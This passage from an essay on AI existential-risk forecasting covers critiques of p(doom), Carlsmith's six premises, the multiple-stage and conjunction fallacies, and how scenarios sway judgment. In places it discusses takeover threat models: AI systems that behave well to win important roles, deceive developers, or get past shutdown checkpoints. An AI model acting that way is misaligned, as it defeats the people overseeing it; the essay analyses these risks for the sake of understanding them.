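Schneier proposes going back to asking what is likely. Records of past terrorism and plane crashes can help answer that question for those risks, but the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody has the means to answer it for human extinction by AI.

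### Probabilities with nothing behind them

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) considers three ways a forecaster might convince a sceptic.

The most familiar way to estimate a risk is to count similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% or so depending on the data. People have tried to estimate the risk of extinction by AI from animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but we can't infer from these how likely people are to build a superintelligent system or to lose control of it.

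A forecaster can also work from a theory. Nobody has recorded an asteroid impact large enough to end civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from them how often large ones occur. Data from nuclear tests help them calculate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical. AI risk depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

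That leaves the forecaster's own judgment. In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and forecasters with strong records spent months trying to persuade each other about the risk of extinction by 2100. The median AI expert put the risk from AI at 3%, and the median forecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters gave figures barely distinguishable from zero. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' reasons and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer.

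Narayanan and Kapoor argue against simply trusting whoever has the best forecasting record, because nobody could detect a habit of exaggerating rare risks from it. In their thought experiment, one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the two forecasters answer different questions. On a standard scoring rule, it would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster came out ahead.

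This conclusion is too strong, because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions in that test. Suppose both answered the same thousand questions, with true probabilities spread evenly below 1%. About five of the events would happen, but the second forecaster would have expected ten. That difference would usually put the better forecaster ahead. But a forecaster who did well on rare floods and coups would still have shown no skill at predicting AI, so the lack of similar cases remains a serious problem.

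Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that published estimates of the risk are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about catastrophe may be more likely to take up forecasting. Some scoring rules also impose an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, which encourages unsure forecasters to give higher estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor set aside reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, on the grounds that people who want to restrict freedom have the burden of proof. That may be a good rule for making laws, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

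Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that risk estimates are much use even for showing that experts are worried, because people interpret the same number so differently. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the risk at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor commented that this was about a thousand times too high for that label, which puts their own limit at around 0.015%.

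### Planning without a forecast

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) offers an alternative view, in which AI keeps becoming more capable but people can stop that capability from turning into power, mostly by controlling what AI systems have access to. It argues that the economic effects will take decades, as they did with electricity, because organisations are slow to change.

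"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that research could settle the matter. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements resolved the question. An estimate of a 10% chance of nuclear war is different, because no measurement now would reveal what governments will decide later.

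Narayanan and Kapoor's main reason for optimism is that AI systems have to earn trust in small jobs before anyone gives them important ones. If a company told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, the company would withdraw it long before letting it run a factory. This is a good answer to stories about machines that take orders too literally. It is less convincing against Christiano's influence-seeking systems, which behave well in small jobs to get important ones. Narayanan and Kapoor treat deception as an engineering problem and point out that developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to help. They may be right, but their confidence that detection will keep up is itself a forecast about systems with no close precedent. They also exclude military AI from their analysis, although armed forces are central to Clymer's scenario and several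 others.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend resilience, which means preparing society to withstand harm and limit the damage. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences for critical infrastructure and more research on how people actually misuse AI. These measures would be worth having even if AI never threatened anyone's survival. They oppose most attempts to limit who can have powerful AI, because such limits are hard to enforce and leave society dependent on a few companies. They admit that some of their proposals, such as encouraging companies to release open models, could make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these cautiously and be ready to change course.

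In May 2026 they returned to the subject in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, where they said that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to reorganise. They still prefer resilience to restricting access, because they expect restrictions to delay the spread of dangerous capabilities by a few months at most.

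One reader of the 2024 essay asked how its authors could call restrictions on AI development unnecessary, and even likely to increase the risk, if nobody can estimate the risk. The reader agreed that policies should work reasonably well if the danger is small, but said they should also do so if it's large. This seems right. Resilience is a sensible response to shocks from which people can recover, but it helps against permanent disempowerment only by stopping earlier and smaller failures from growing.

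### Has any of it happened?

In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) responded to *AI 2027* and Yudkowsky and Soares's book by checking their story against the evidence to date. He argued that the story requires three things: AI that keeps improving itself without human help, AI with its own strategic awareness, and lethal misalignment that nobody can fix. The mathematician I. J. Good had suggested in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, which would design a better one still, but El Louadi wrote that nobody had yet observed any of the three. He concluded that near-term catastrophe was improbable and that governments should concentrate on job losses, bias and the power of a few companies.

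The evidence from 2026 is clearest on self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. It adds that AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude, under human supervision, had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February.

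Narayanan replied that handing tasks to AI is a long way from an intelligence explosion. He noted that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, but they still need people and release software only moderately faster. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. A higher level of automation on Anthropic's chart, which Narayanan took to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He expects people to keep the work that nobody can specify precisely enough to hand over, and thinks this will help them stay in control.

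So El Louadi's claim was still true of complete self-improvement, but it had become a worse guide to the future. He had argued that people controlled every stage of AI development. People still supervised it in August 2026, but at Anthropic they led a shrinking share of the work. Sixty years without an intelligence explosion is also weaker evidence than it seems, because for most of that time no machine could do any useful AI research. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, argued that an explosion isn't imminent, but Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, expects superintelligence by 2030, while accepting that current models lack learning abilities that people need in real jobs.

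El Louadi offers two charts as evidence that no acceleration has begun, but neither could easily have shown one. In the first, he calculated the line labelled as observed progress from the growth in computing power, using a formula that turns steady growth in computing into steady improvement. The line would have been smooth however the models had performed. The second chart compares rising research spending with shrinking yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, which fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU scores can't exceed 100%, so the gains had to shrink as the models approached that limit.

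The other two items on El Louadi's list are harder to test. Narayanan and Kapoor, who are not alarmists, accept that leading models have already shown some deception. That is far from a long-term plan to gain power, but it makes "none observed" too simple. If misalignment were lethal and impossible to fix, people could be certain of it only when it was too late to use the information. El Louadi concedes that data up to 2025 can't rule out a later acceleration.

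The two sides may not disagree much about what has happened so far. *Why They Disagree* compares the views of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and Roman Yampolskiy. Both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. A list of things that haven't happened yet won't settle either question.

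### Deciding before the evidence arrives

The obvious reply to El Louadi is that some evidence comes too late. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) discuss the argument that humanity will pass several checkpoints at which people can still decline to build a superintelligent system, refuse to give it weapons, keep control of the resources it needs or switch it off. They think the later checkpoints are unreliable, because a system much better than people at planning and persuasion could get resources and help anyway. This partly follows from how they define superintelligence, and a sceptic can doubt that anyone will build such a system. But if the later checkpoints might fail, people have to rely on the earlier ones, which means deciding before they have seen a superintelligent system do anything.

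Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may arrive too late. Narayanan has moved somewhat towards precaution on self-improvement. Although nobody has observed a closed loop in which AI develops AI without human involvement, he thinks one could upset the balance that keeps humans in control, and he considers it a better target for regulation than computing power.

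Another reply is that policymakers rely on a probability even when they refuse to state one. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. The rule pays for itself if that chance is above 0.2%, so a government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower. Stating the figure at least lets other people challenge it. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a response to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, defends using probabilities in policy even for rare and unprecedented events.

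The calculation gives a threshold but no way of knowing which side of it we are on. It also assumes someone knows how much the rule would help. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers pointed out that p(doom) doesn't contain this information, because it isn't clear which precautions the forecasters have already taken into account. A government might also reject the rule for a reason other than cost. Narayanan and Kapoor believe a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that others can reasonably reject.

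Critics are right that there are no useful past cases of extinction, but that would be true whether the risk was high or low. The lack of cases is as much a reason to distrust a confident estimate of 0.01% as one of 20%. *Radical Optionality* proposes that governments build their ability to understand and oversee advanced AI now, so that they have more options later, an approach that depends less on either estimate.

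### Where the objections apply

These sceptics' objections weaken claims about how likely an AI catastrophe is, but none shows that one is impossible. A general argument may identify conditions that would make a takeover more probable, and a scenario may show how one could happen, but neither provides the data to justify choosing 3% over 0.38%. El Louadi's record gives some support to the view that catastrophe wasn't imminent in 2025, and rather less to a forecast for 2030.

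Schneier's point about switching is a strong reason not to build a safeguard around a single scenario when an intelligent opponent could choose another. It doesn't count against limiting an AI system's permissions, which would obstruct many plans. His complaint about costs applies here too. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can tell a power station's operator which attackers to prepare for without stating how likely they are, but somebody had to decide not to require defences against an army. An AI company has to make a similar choice, with much less evidence, when it decides how capable an attacker to simulate.

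## How stories and general arguments should change a probability

Each detail Clymer adds to a story of AI takeover makes that particular story less likely, but a takeover could also happen in other ways. Some readers find a takeover more believable after reading the story. Others count the steps and decide that a disaster with so many requirements must be very unlikely, which is true of Clymer's story but doesn't follow for takeovers in general.

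### What detail does to a story

For any two events *A* and *B*,

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \le P(A)$$

The factor *P*(*B* | *A*) is a conditional probability, the chance of *B* if *A* happens. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an AI system copies itself onto outside servers, and a 50% chance, if it does, that it rents more servers with money it makes online. The chance of both is 5%, and it could not exceed 10% even if the second step were certain to follow the first.

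People often judge a detailed event to be more likely than a plainer event that includes it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. In a well-known problem by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. Most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller.

In a 1983 paper, Tversky and Kahneman reported that professional forecasters do something similar with scenarios. In July 1982, they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them analysts for companies, universities or research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that Russia would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. Everyone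 answered on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. The geometric mean, which limits the effect of a few high answers, was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The second group's average was more than three times as high, even though its scenario included the suspension and added another event.

The gap was smaller for a question about oil. Forecasters gave a 0.22% probability to a 30% fall in American oil consumption, and 0.36% to the same fall along with a dramatic rise in oil prices. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that a large fall in consumption already makes people think of high prices, so mentioning them raises the estimate less.

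Much of the effect seems to come from a causal link between the details. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man in a health survey, 58% thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's heart attack and another man's age, only 29% made the mistake. AI scenarios contain many such causal links. In Clymer's story, the company carries on because its competitors are only months behind. That explanation makes the decision feel more likely, even though it is one more thing that has to be true.

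The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig objected to the Linda problem because people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. When researchers asked instead how many of 100 women like Linda would fit each description, the error rate fell from about 85% to about 20%. Other studies found no such improvement, and people also make the mistake when they bet real money. The second objection hardly applies to the Istanbul study, because no forecaster saw both versions.

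Because the groups were separate, however, no individual forecaster broke the rule, and the study can't show which group was further from the truth. The 0.47% may have been too high because an invasion made a good story, or the 0.14% may have been too low because the first group didn't think of an invasion. Neither event happened in 1983, which was very likely under either figure. Similarly, someone who has just read Clymer may overestimate the chance of an AI takeover, while someone who answers the bare question may underestimate it because they can't think of how it would happen.

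Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but could badly mislead people who relied mainly on them to estimate a probability. They also noticed that scenarios can lead people to underestimate a probability. A story suits an outcome that follows from a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, better than an equally probable outcome that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a careful plan failing. If an AI company's safety plan could fail in a hundred obscure ways, people who judge it by the most convincing story of failure may think it safer than it is.

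### From one story to the outcome

The probability of a catastrophe *C* is the sum over all the separate ways it could happen:

$$P(C) = P(S_1) + P(S_2) + P(S_3) + \dots$$

Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely complete stories that end in catastrophe, and no two can both come true. If their combined probability is 10%, each has a probability of 0.01%. A critic can correctly call every one of them very unlikely without giving any reason to change the 10%.

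Refuting a whole class of stories has more effect. Suppose that engineered pandemics account for 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk, and biologists then show that no AI system could make one. The risk falls to 6.25%, because the remaining 6 points are divided by the 96% of possibilities that are left. If people instead block that route with better defences, and an AI system would find another way in half of those cases, the risk falls only to 8%.

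### Silver's six stages

Critics of a scenario often split it into stages, estimate the probability of each and multiply the results. This method is valid if every stage is necessary and each probability is conditional on the stages before it, but it can still give a badly wrong answer.

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. In an extract that appeared in HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015), Silver explained that he had given Trump an even chance of getting through each of the six stages still ahead, for a combined chance of about 1.6%.

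Yudkowsky used this estimate to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many stages and gets a falsely low probability by multiplying stage probabilities that are too low. He said people do this because they don't revise their view of the world enough when they imagine the earlier stages succeeding, and because they overlook other ways the event could happen. They also avoid probabilities near 100%, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely. When Yudkowsky was writing, Trump had passed four of the six stages, and prediction markets gave him a 74% chance of the nomination, while Silver's reasoning implied 25%.

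A simple model shows how much the first habit matters. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong, with a 90% chance of passing each stage, or weak, with a 10% chance. The candidate's chance of passing any one stage, taken alone, is 50%, as in Silver's estimate. But the chance of passing all six is about 27%, because a strong candidate does so more than half the time and a weak one almost never does. A candidate who has passed four stages is almost certainly strong, and has about an 81% chance of passing the other two.

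*A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) pointed out that the other candidates faced hurdles too. If all 17 had to pass six stages at 50% each, their chances would add up to only about 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win. This is a useful check on the method, but it isn't quite fair to Silver, because some of his stages were specific to Trump, whom he expected the party to go to great lengths to stop.

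One surprising result doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Silver himself raised his estimate, giving Trump 12% or 13% in early January 2016, according to Morris (2016) in Fortune. That May, in a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low but that 10% or 15% would have been "entirely appropriate". Six stages with a chance of about 71% each give 12.5%. People might not argue much over whether any one stage has a chance of 50% or 71%, but using 71% for all six makes the final probability eight times as high.

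### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI has the same structure as Silver's. In April 2021 he gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. In 2023, forecasters with strong records worked through the same premises for the forecasting company Good Judgment.

| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's estimate, 2021 | Running product | Forecasters' median, 2023 |
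|---|---|---|---|
| People can build AI systems that plan, understand power and outperform humans at tasks that confer it | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 13.5% | 25% |
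| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% |

The product is 5.1%, which Carlsmith rounded to 5%. He treated it as a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI by 2070, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases might add a percentage point or two. By May 2022 his overall estimate had risen above 10%.

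The 40% for the fifth premise is the chance that AI will disempower humanity in a world where people have already built dangerous systems, deployed them and suffered a trillion dollars of damage. Carlsmith's estimate of the overall chance of disempowerment is 5.4%. If a reader accepts Carlsmith's other figures but enters 5% for the fifth premise because a takeover sounds far-fetched, the total falls to 0.6%. That reader has counted the same doubts twice, because doubts about whether anyone will build such systems already lowered the earlier figures.

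Conditional estimates also make it easy to update when part of the argument is settled. Someone who becomes certain of the first two premises and keeps Carlsmith's other four figures should raise the total from 5% to about 10%.

The forecasters' answers suggest that even skilled people find this kind of calculation awkward. Multiplying their median estimates for the six premises gives 0.2%, but they put the probability that all six were true at 1%. Part of the gap may arise because the product of several medians needn't equal the median of each forecaster's product. We would also expect such a gap if the forecasters had trouble imagining worlds in which the earlier premises had come true.

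Carlsmith tried to guard against the multiple-stage fallacy. He rewrote the argument with three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. He also restated it as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe. He admitted that these checks didn't help much, because he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and had adjusted his figures to make the results agree. With low or high estimates for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 0.1% to 40%.

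Carlsmith's better defence is that a short argument can depend on several claims without making that obvious. Grace's three-line version seems to require less than Carlsmith's six premises, but it needs a strong kind of goal-directedness, and a reader who misses this will give it too high a probability. Carlsmith also points out that a bias in one method doesn't show that another is better, and that some events require many things to happen. Yudkowsky says he has never reasoned in stages and advises others not to. But someone who only guesses at the final answer still has to weigh the same considerations, and others can't correct them if they aren't written down.

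Breaking the argument down also shows where people disagree. The researchers and philosophers who reviewed Carlsmith's report gave overall estimates ranging from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to more than 77% (Soares). Thorstad's estimate is so low mainly because he gave 0.1% to the third premise and 0.5% to the fifth. Soares gave 95% to a premise much like the third. The two could learn more by arguing about how hard it is to build safe systems than by comparing their overall estimates.

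A similar dispute followed the publication of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the risk from misaligned AI at 2.6%, after multiplying five chances:

1. People build superintelligent agents (90%).
2. Ordinary training doesn't align them (30%).
3. Better alignment methods fail too (30%).
4. Nobody shuts the systems down after a near miss (40%).
5. The systems are able to defeat humanity (80%).

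The blogger said that each figure already assumed the earlier stages had gone wrong. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that a person can intend to make that assumption and still fail to do so. If ordinary training has failed, for instance, alignment is probably hard, so the better methods are more likely to fail too. Changing the third and fourth figures to 60% would raise the total from 2.6% to 7.8%. Harms also thought the stages left out other routes to disaster, including people's deliberate misuse of AI, which the blogger had separately put at 8%.

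### The same mistake in reverse

Someone who lists many routes to catastrophe can get a probability that is too high. Suppose there are five routes, each with a 20% chance. Adding them gives 100%, which is correct only if no two can happen together. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.8^5 \approx 67\%$$

If the five always happen together or not at all, it is only 20%.

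Most lists of AI scenarios probably fall somewhere in between, because the routes share requirements. Suppose all five routes need an AI system that can deceive its developers for months, and there is a 25% chance that such a system exists. If it does, each route has an independent 80% chance of succeeding. Each route still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 25%, compared with 67% if the routes were fully independent. In this example, a method that reliably caught deception would remove nearly all the risk, while blocking any single route would hardly change it. Soares's one-in-eight chance of survival similarly depends on treating his three requirements as independent.

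Splitting time into stages can have the same effect. Harms imagines someone who gives humanity a 99% chance of surviving superintelligent AI in each of the next hundred years, because 99% sounds reasonable for a year nobody knows anything about. That implies a 63% chance of a catastrophe within the century. But if people had lived alongside such systems until 2092, that would be strong evidence that they knew how to do it, and 2093 should be much safer than the first year.

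### What a story is worth as evidence

A story can also change how likely a reader should think the outcome is. How far it should do so depends on how likely somebody would be to produce such a story if the danger were real, and how likely if it weren't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

A reader might start with a 10% probability of an AI catastrophe, which is odds of 1 to 9. People in the industry hold similar views. Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* reported that Evan Hubinger had put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%.

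Suppose researchers now look for a coherent story of how the catastrophe could happen. If the danger is real, they have a 95% chance of finding one. If it isn't, they still have an 80% chance, since a skilled writer can make many things that will never happen sound coherent. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19. When the researchers find a story, the reader's probability should become

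$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.95}{0.10 \times 0.95 + 0.90 \times 0.80} \approx 12\%$$

The search has a 5% chance of failing if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is one quarter, and the probability of the hypothesis falls from 10% to about 3%.

These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever stories are easy to write. Finding a story is weak evidence because people would probably have found one anyway. Failing to find one after a serious attempt is surprising, so it can be much stronger evidence. In this example, the search has an 81.5% chance of raising the probability slightly and an 18.5% chance of lowering it a lot, and the average of the two resulting probabilities, weighted by those chances, is the original 10%. Anyone who would worry more after hearing a good story should therefore worry less if a proper search finds none.

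Failing to find a story is strong evidence against a danger only if the search was serious. If someone spends an afternoon looking, with a 60% chance of finding a story if the danger is real and a 55% chance if it isn't, finding none should lower a 10% probability of danger only to about 9%.

A story is stronger evidence when the people looking for it have strict standards. The sceptical RAND researchers, for example, rejected nuclear war as a way to kill everyone because it would leave survivors. Suppose a team like that would accept a story 60% of the time if the danger were real and 20% of the time if it weren't. Finding one would raise a 10% probability of danger to 25%. But the RAND team asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, so its findings should change a reader's view of AI's capabilities but hardly affect their view of its goals.

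Stories can also matter a lot to someone whose main doubt is whether a route exists. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50% chance that AI has no way to disempower humanity, and a 20% chance that it will do so if there is a way. Demonstrating that a route exists would double the reader's overall risk estimate from 10% to 20%. But a coherent story is seldom a demonstration, and a reader who never doubted that a route existed would learn almost nothing from the story.

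More stories from the same source add little evidence, because a writer who can make one takeover sound coherent can probably do the same for nine more, whether or not the danger is real. Treating ten such stories as independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.19, would overstate their weight and raise a 10% estimate to about 38%. A new story should change the estimate only if the reader learns something new from it, such as a way round a defence that seemed reliable.

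### What a general argument is worth as evidence

How much a general argument should raise a probability depends on how much more often people find equally plausible arguments for true conclusions than for false ones. For example, if 10 of 100 past warnings about new technologies were correct, a similar new warning would start with a 10% probability of being correct. If careful people had found a plausible general argument for 9 of the 10 correct warnings and 27 of the 90 false ones, three quarters of those arguments would have had false conclusions. Hearing such an argument for the new warning should still raise its probability from 10% to 25%. If plausible arguments had supported 68 of the 90 false warnings, the probability should rise only to about 12%.

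A poor record isn't enough to dismiss a general argument, because the record has to be compared with how often such warnings are true. There is no agreed list of past arguments for this comparison, and the result depends on which ones are included. Arguments from well-tested physical theories would make the record look good, while arguments about how whole societies will respond to an invention would probably make it look worse. The argument about AI includes reasoning of both kinds.

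One can also check an argument against others that have the same structure and a known answer. Belrose and Pope, for example, showed that counting functions would lead to the false conclusion that networks can't learn addition. This is a reason to expect similar counting arguments to fail, though a weaker one if Hubinger is right that counting network settings avoids the problem. A mathematical proof rules out most errors of reasoning, but its assumptions may still not fit the system it is used to describe. Turner's theorem is correct, so the relevant track record is how often correct theorems about ideal agents have accurately described the systems engineers later built.

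Carlsmith had doubts of this kind about his own argument. It felt like "a very specific way things could go", and he suspected that such visions of the future are usually wrong, often for reasons nobody had considered. He also noted that most of the people he discussed it with were friends and colleagues who already worried about AI. People who find an argument convincing tend to stay and work on it while others leave, so agreement among those who remain is weak evidence that it is right. Carlsmith tried to allow for all this in his estimates, but only roughly.

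Anyone who might have missed a flaw should also be less confident than the argument itself would justify. Suppose someone thinks an argument has a 40% chance of being sound, that catastrophe is 95% likely if it is, and that it is 5% likely otherwise. The overall probability is

$$0.40 \times 0.95 + 0.60 \times 0.05 = 41\%$$

More detailed reasoning within the argument could raise the 95% to 99%, but this would add less than two percentage points to the total. Checking whether the argument is sound could change the total far more, because finding a fatal flaw would lower it to the 5% that the person's other reasons for concern support.

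## How imagining a disaster affects judgment of its likelihood

A story like Clymer's can make an AI takeover seem more likely without adding much evidence. The usual psychological explanation is availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind.

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1974) compares mental shortcuts such as availability, which means judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, to the way people judge distance. A hill with sharp outlines looks close. This shortcut usually works because nearer things tend to look sharper, but on a very clear day it makes hills look closer than they are. Availability also usually works, because common events are easier to remember and likely events are easier to imagine. It fails when an event is easy to picture for another reason, such as a writer's skill at describing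 it.

They demonstrated this by asking people to estimate how many different committees of two, or of eight, a group of ten could form. The answer is 45 in both cases, because every choice of two people to serve is also a choice of eight to leave out. But the median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. Small committees are easier to imagine, and people took this as a sign that there were more of them.

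Tversky and Kahneman thought people judge the risk of an expedition by imagining difficulties it isn't equipped to handle. Vivid descriptions of many such difficulties can make the expedition look extremely dangerous, even if those difficulties are unlikely. It can look much too safe if some of the real dangers are hard to imagine or nobody thinks of them. Detailed AI scenarios are more likely to make people overestimate risk, while general arguments are more likely to make them underestimate it.

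### Imagining who will win

Earlier experiments had found that people who explain why a hypothetical event might happen come to see it as more likely. *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) tested whether imagining the event, without explaining it, has the same effect. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave Carter a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did, although they had learned nothing new about the race from the exercise.

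In a second experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major bowl game, but there was no such effect on predictions of its season record.

In both experiments, students who also explained the imagined event gave much the same answers as those who only imagined it. This is in some tension with Tversky and Kahneman's later finding that a causal link between two details made people about twice as likely to misjudge them. With fewer than 100 students in each experiment, Carroll could easily have missed a modest effect of explanation. But if imagining is enough, a scene from an AI story might make a disaster seem more likely even to a reader who isn't convinced by the story's reasoning.

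*Constructing Memory, Imagination, and Empathy* (Gaesser, 2013) reviews work in which people rated a social event, such as a job interview or a first date, as more plausible after imagining it repeatedly. *Thinking About Low-Probability Events* reports two experiments with mock jurors in a murder case. When the jurors could easily imagine other people whose DNA would match the sample, they gave more weight to the defendant's claim that the match was a coincidence.

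How easily examples come to mind can affect judgment more than how many there are. *The Availability Heuristic*, by Kitzmann and Mistele, describes a 1991 experiment in which people recalled either 6 or 12 times they had been assertive. Those who recalled 6 rated themselves as more assertive, apparently because finding 12 was hard. Similarly, someone asked for a dozen routes to an AI catastrophe might struggle after eight and decide that the danger is small, while someone asked for three might find them easily and decide that it is large.

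### How Canada's futures added up to 158%

Some consultants help businesses imagine a wide range of futures, partly to make managers less overconfident. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tried this technique on political experts, who imagined various ways Canada might break up and various futures for Japan's economy. *Mind Wide Open*, a post by the economist Bryan Caplan, summarises the results from Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment*.

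Before the exercise, the probabilities the experts gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100%, as they should. Afterwards, the average total for Canada was 158%. The experts had raised their probabilities for every outcome, including those that didn't happen.

Tetlock calls experts who draw on many different ideas foxes, and those who rely on one big theory hedgehogs. Foxes are usually better forecasters, but in this exercise the foxes who specialised in the subject made the largest errors. The hedgehogs' habit of dismissing odd possibilities protected them. A specialist with an open mind can presumably supply convincing details for almost any story about Canada. This is worrying for AI forecasting, because open-minded specialists are also the people one would want to assess AI scenarios.

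Probability estimates that total 158% are wrong whatever later happened to Canada. That the country stayed together is weaker evidence against the experts' higher estimates, because fairly likely events often fail to happen. In a 1995 referendum, Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point.

Support theory, which Tversky and the psychologist Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, gives a more precise explanation than availability alone. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events, and each description has some amount of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind. The judged probability of *A* rather than *B* is

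$$P(A \text{ rather than } B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

People tend to judge an event more likely when the ways it could happen are listed, because the list reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked and makes others more prominent. For example, they tend to judge "Canada breaks up because Quebec leaves, because Alberta leaves, or for some other reason" more likely than "Canada breaks up", although both describe the same event. This error comes from dividing an event into several possibilities, unlike the conjunction fallacy, which comes from adding details to one event.

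An invented example shows how a total can get so high. Suppose there are four possible futures, and each has a support of 1 when somebody describes it. Someone who kept all four in mind would give each a 25% chance. But suppose this person considers them one at a time, and thinks of the other three only as "anything else". If that vague phrase has a support of 1.5 instead of 3, the future under consideration gets

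$$\frac{1}{1 + 1.5} = 40\%$$

After the person has considered all four in this way, the total is 160%.

A simple precaution is to check that the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%. According to *Better forecasting*, a later programme taught this rule when training forecasters to develop scenarios. But scaling the numbers down to 100% doesn't always correct an inflated estimate. Suppose an expert gives Canada a 30% chance of breaking up and a 70% chance of staying together, then reads several stories about a break-up and raises the 30% to 88% without changing the 70%. Dividing both figures by the new total of 158% gives a 56% chance of a break-up, which is still almost twice the original estimate.

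Scaling works better if the expert has imagined every outcome in similar detail. For AI, the expert would also need to read equally detailed accounts of how people keep control, including dull ones in which a company finds a fault and fixes it.

### Dangers that nobody lists

The opposite error appears in research on fault trees, which are diagrams engineers use to organise the ways a system can fail. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) used a tree for a car that won't start. One group of mechanics saw a full tree with seven main branches, including ignition faults, fuel faults, vandalism and a branch for all other problems. They imagined 100 cases of a car not starting and estimated how many belonged to each branch. Another group did the same with a tree missing three of the main branches.

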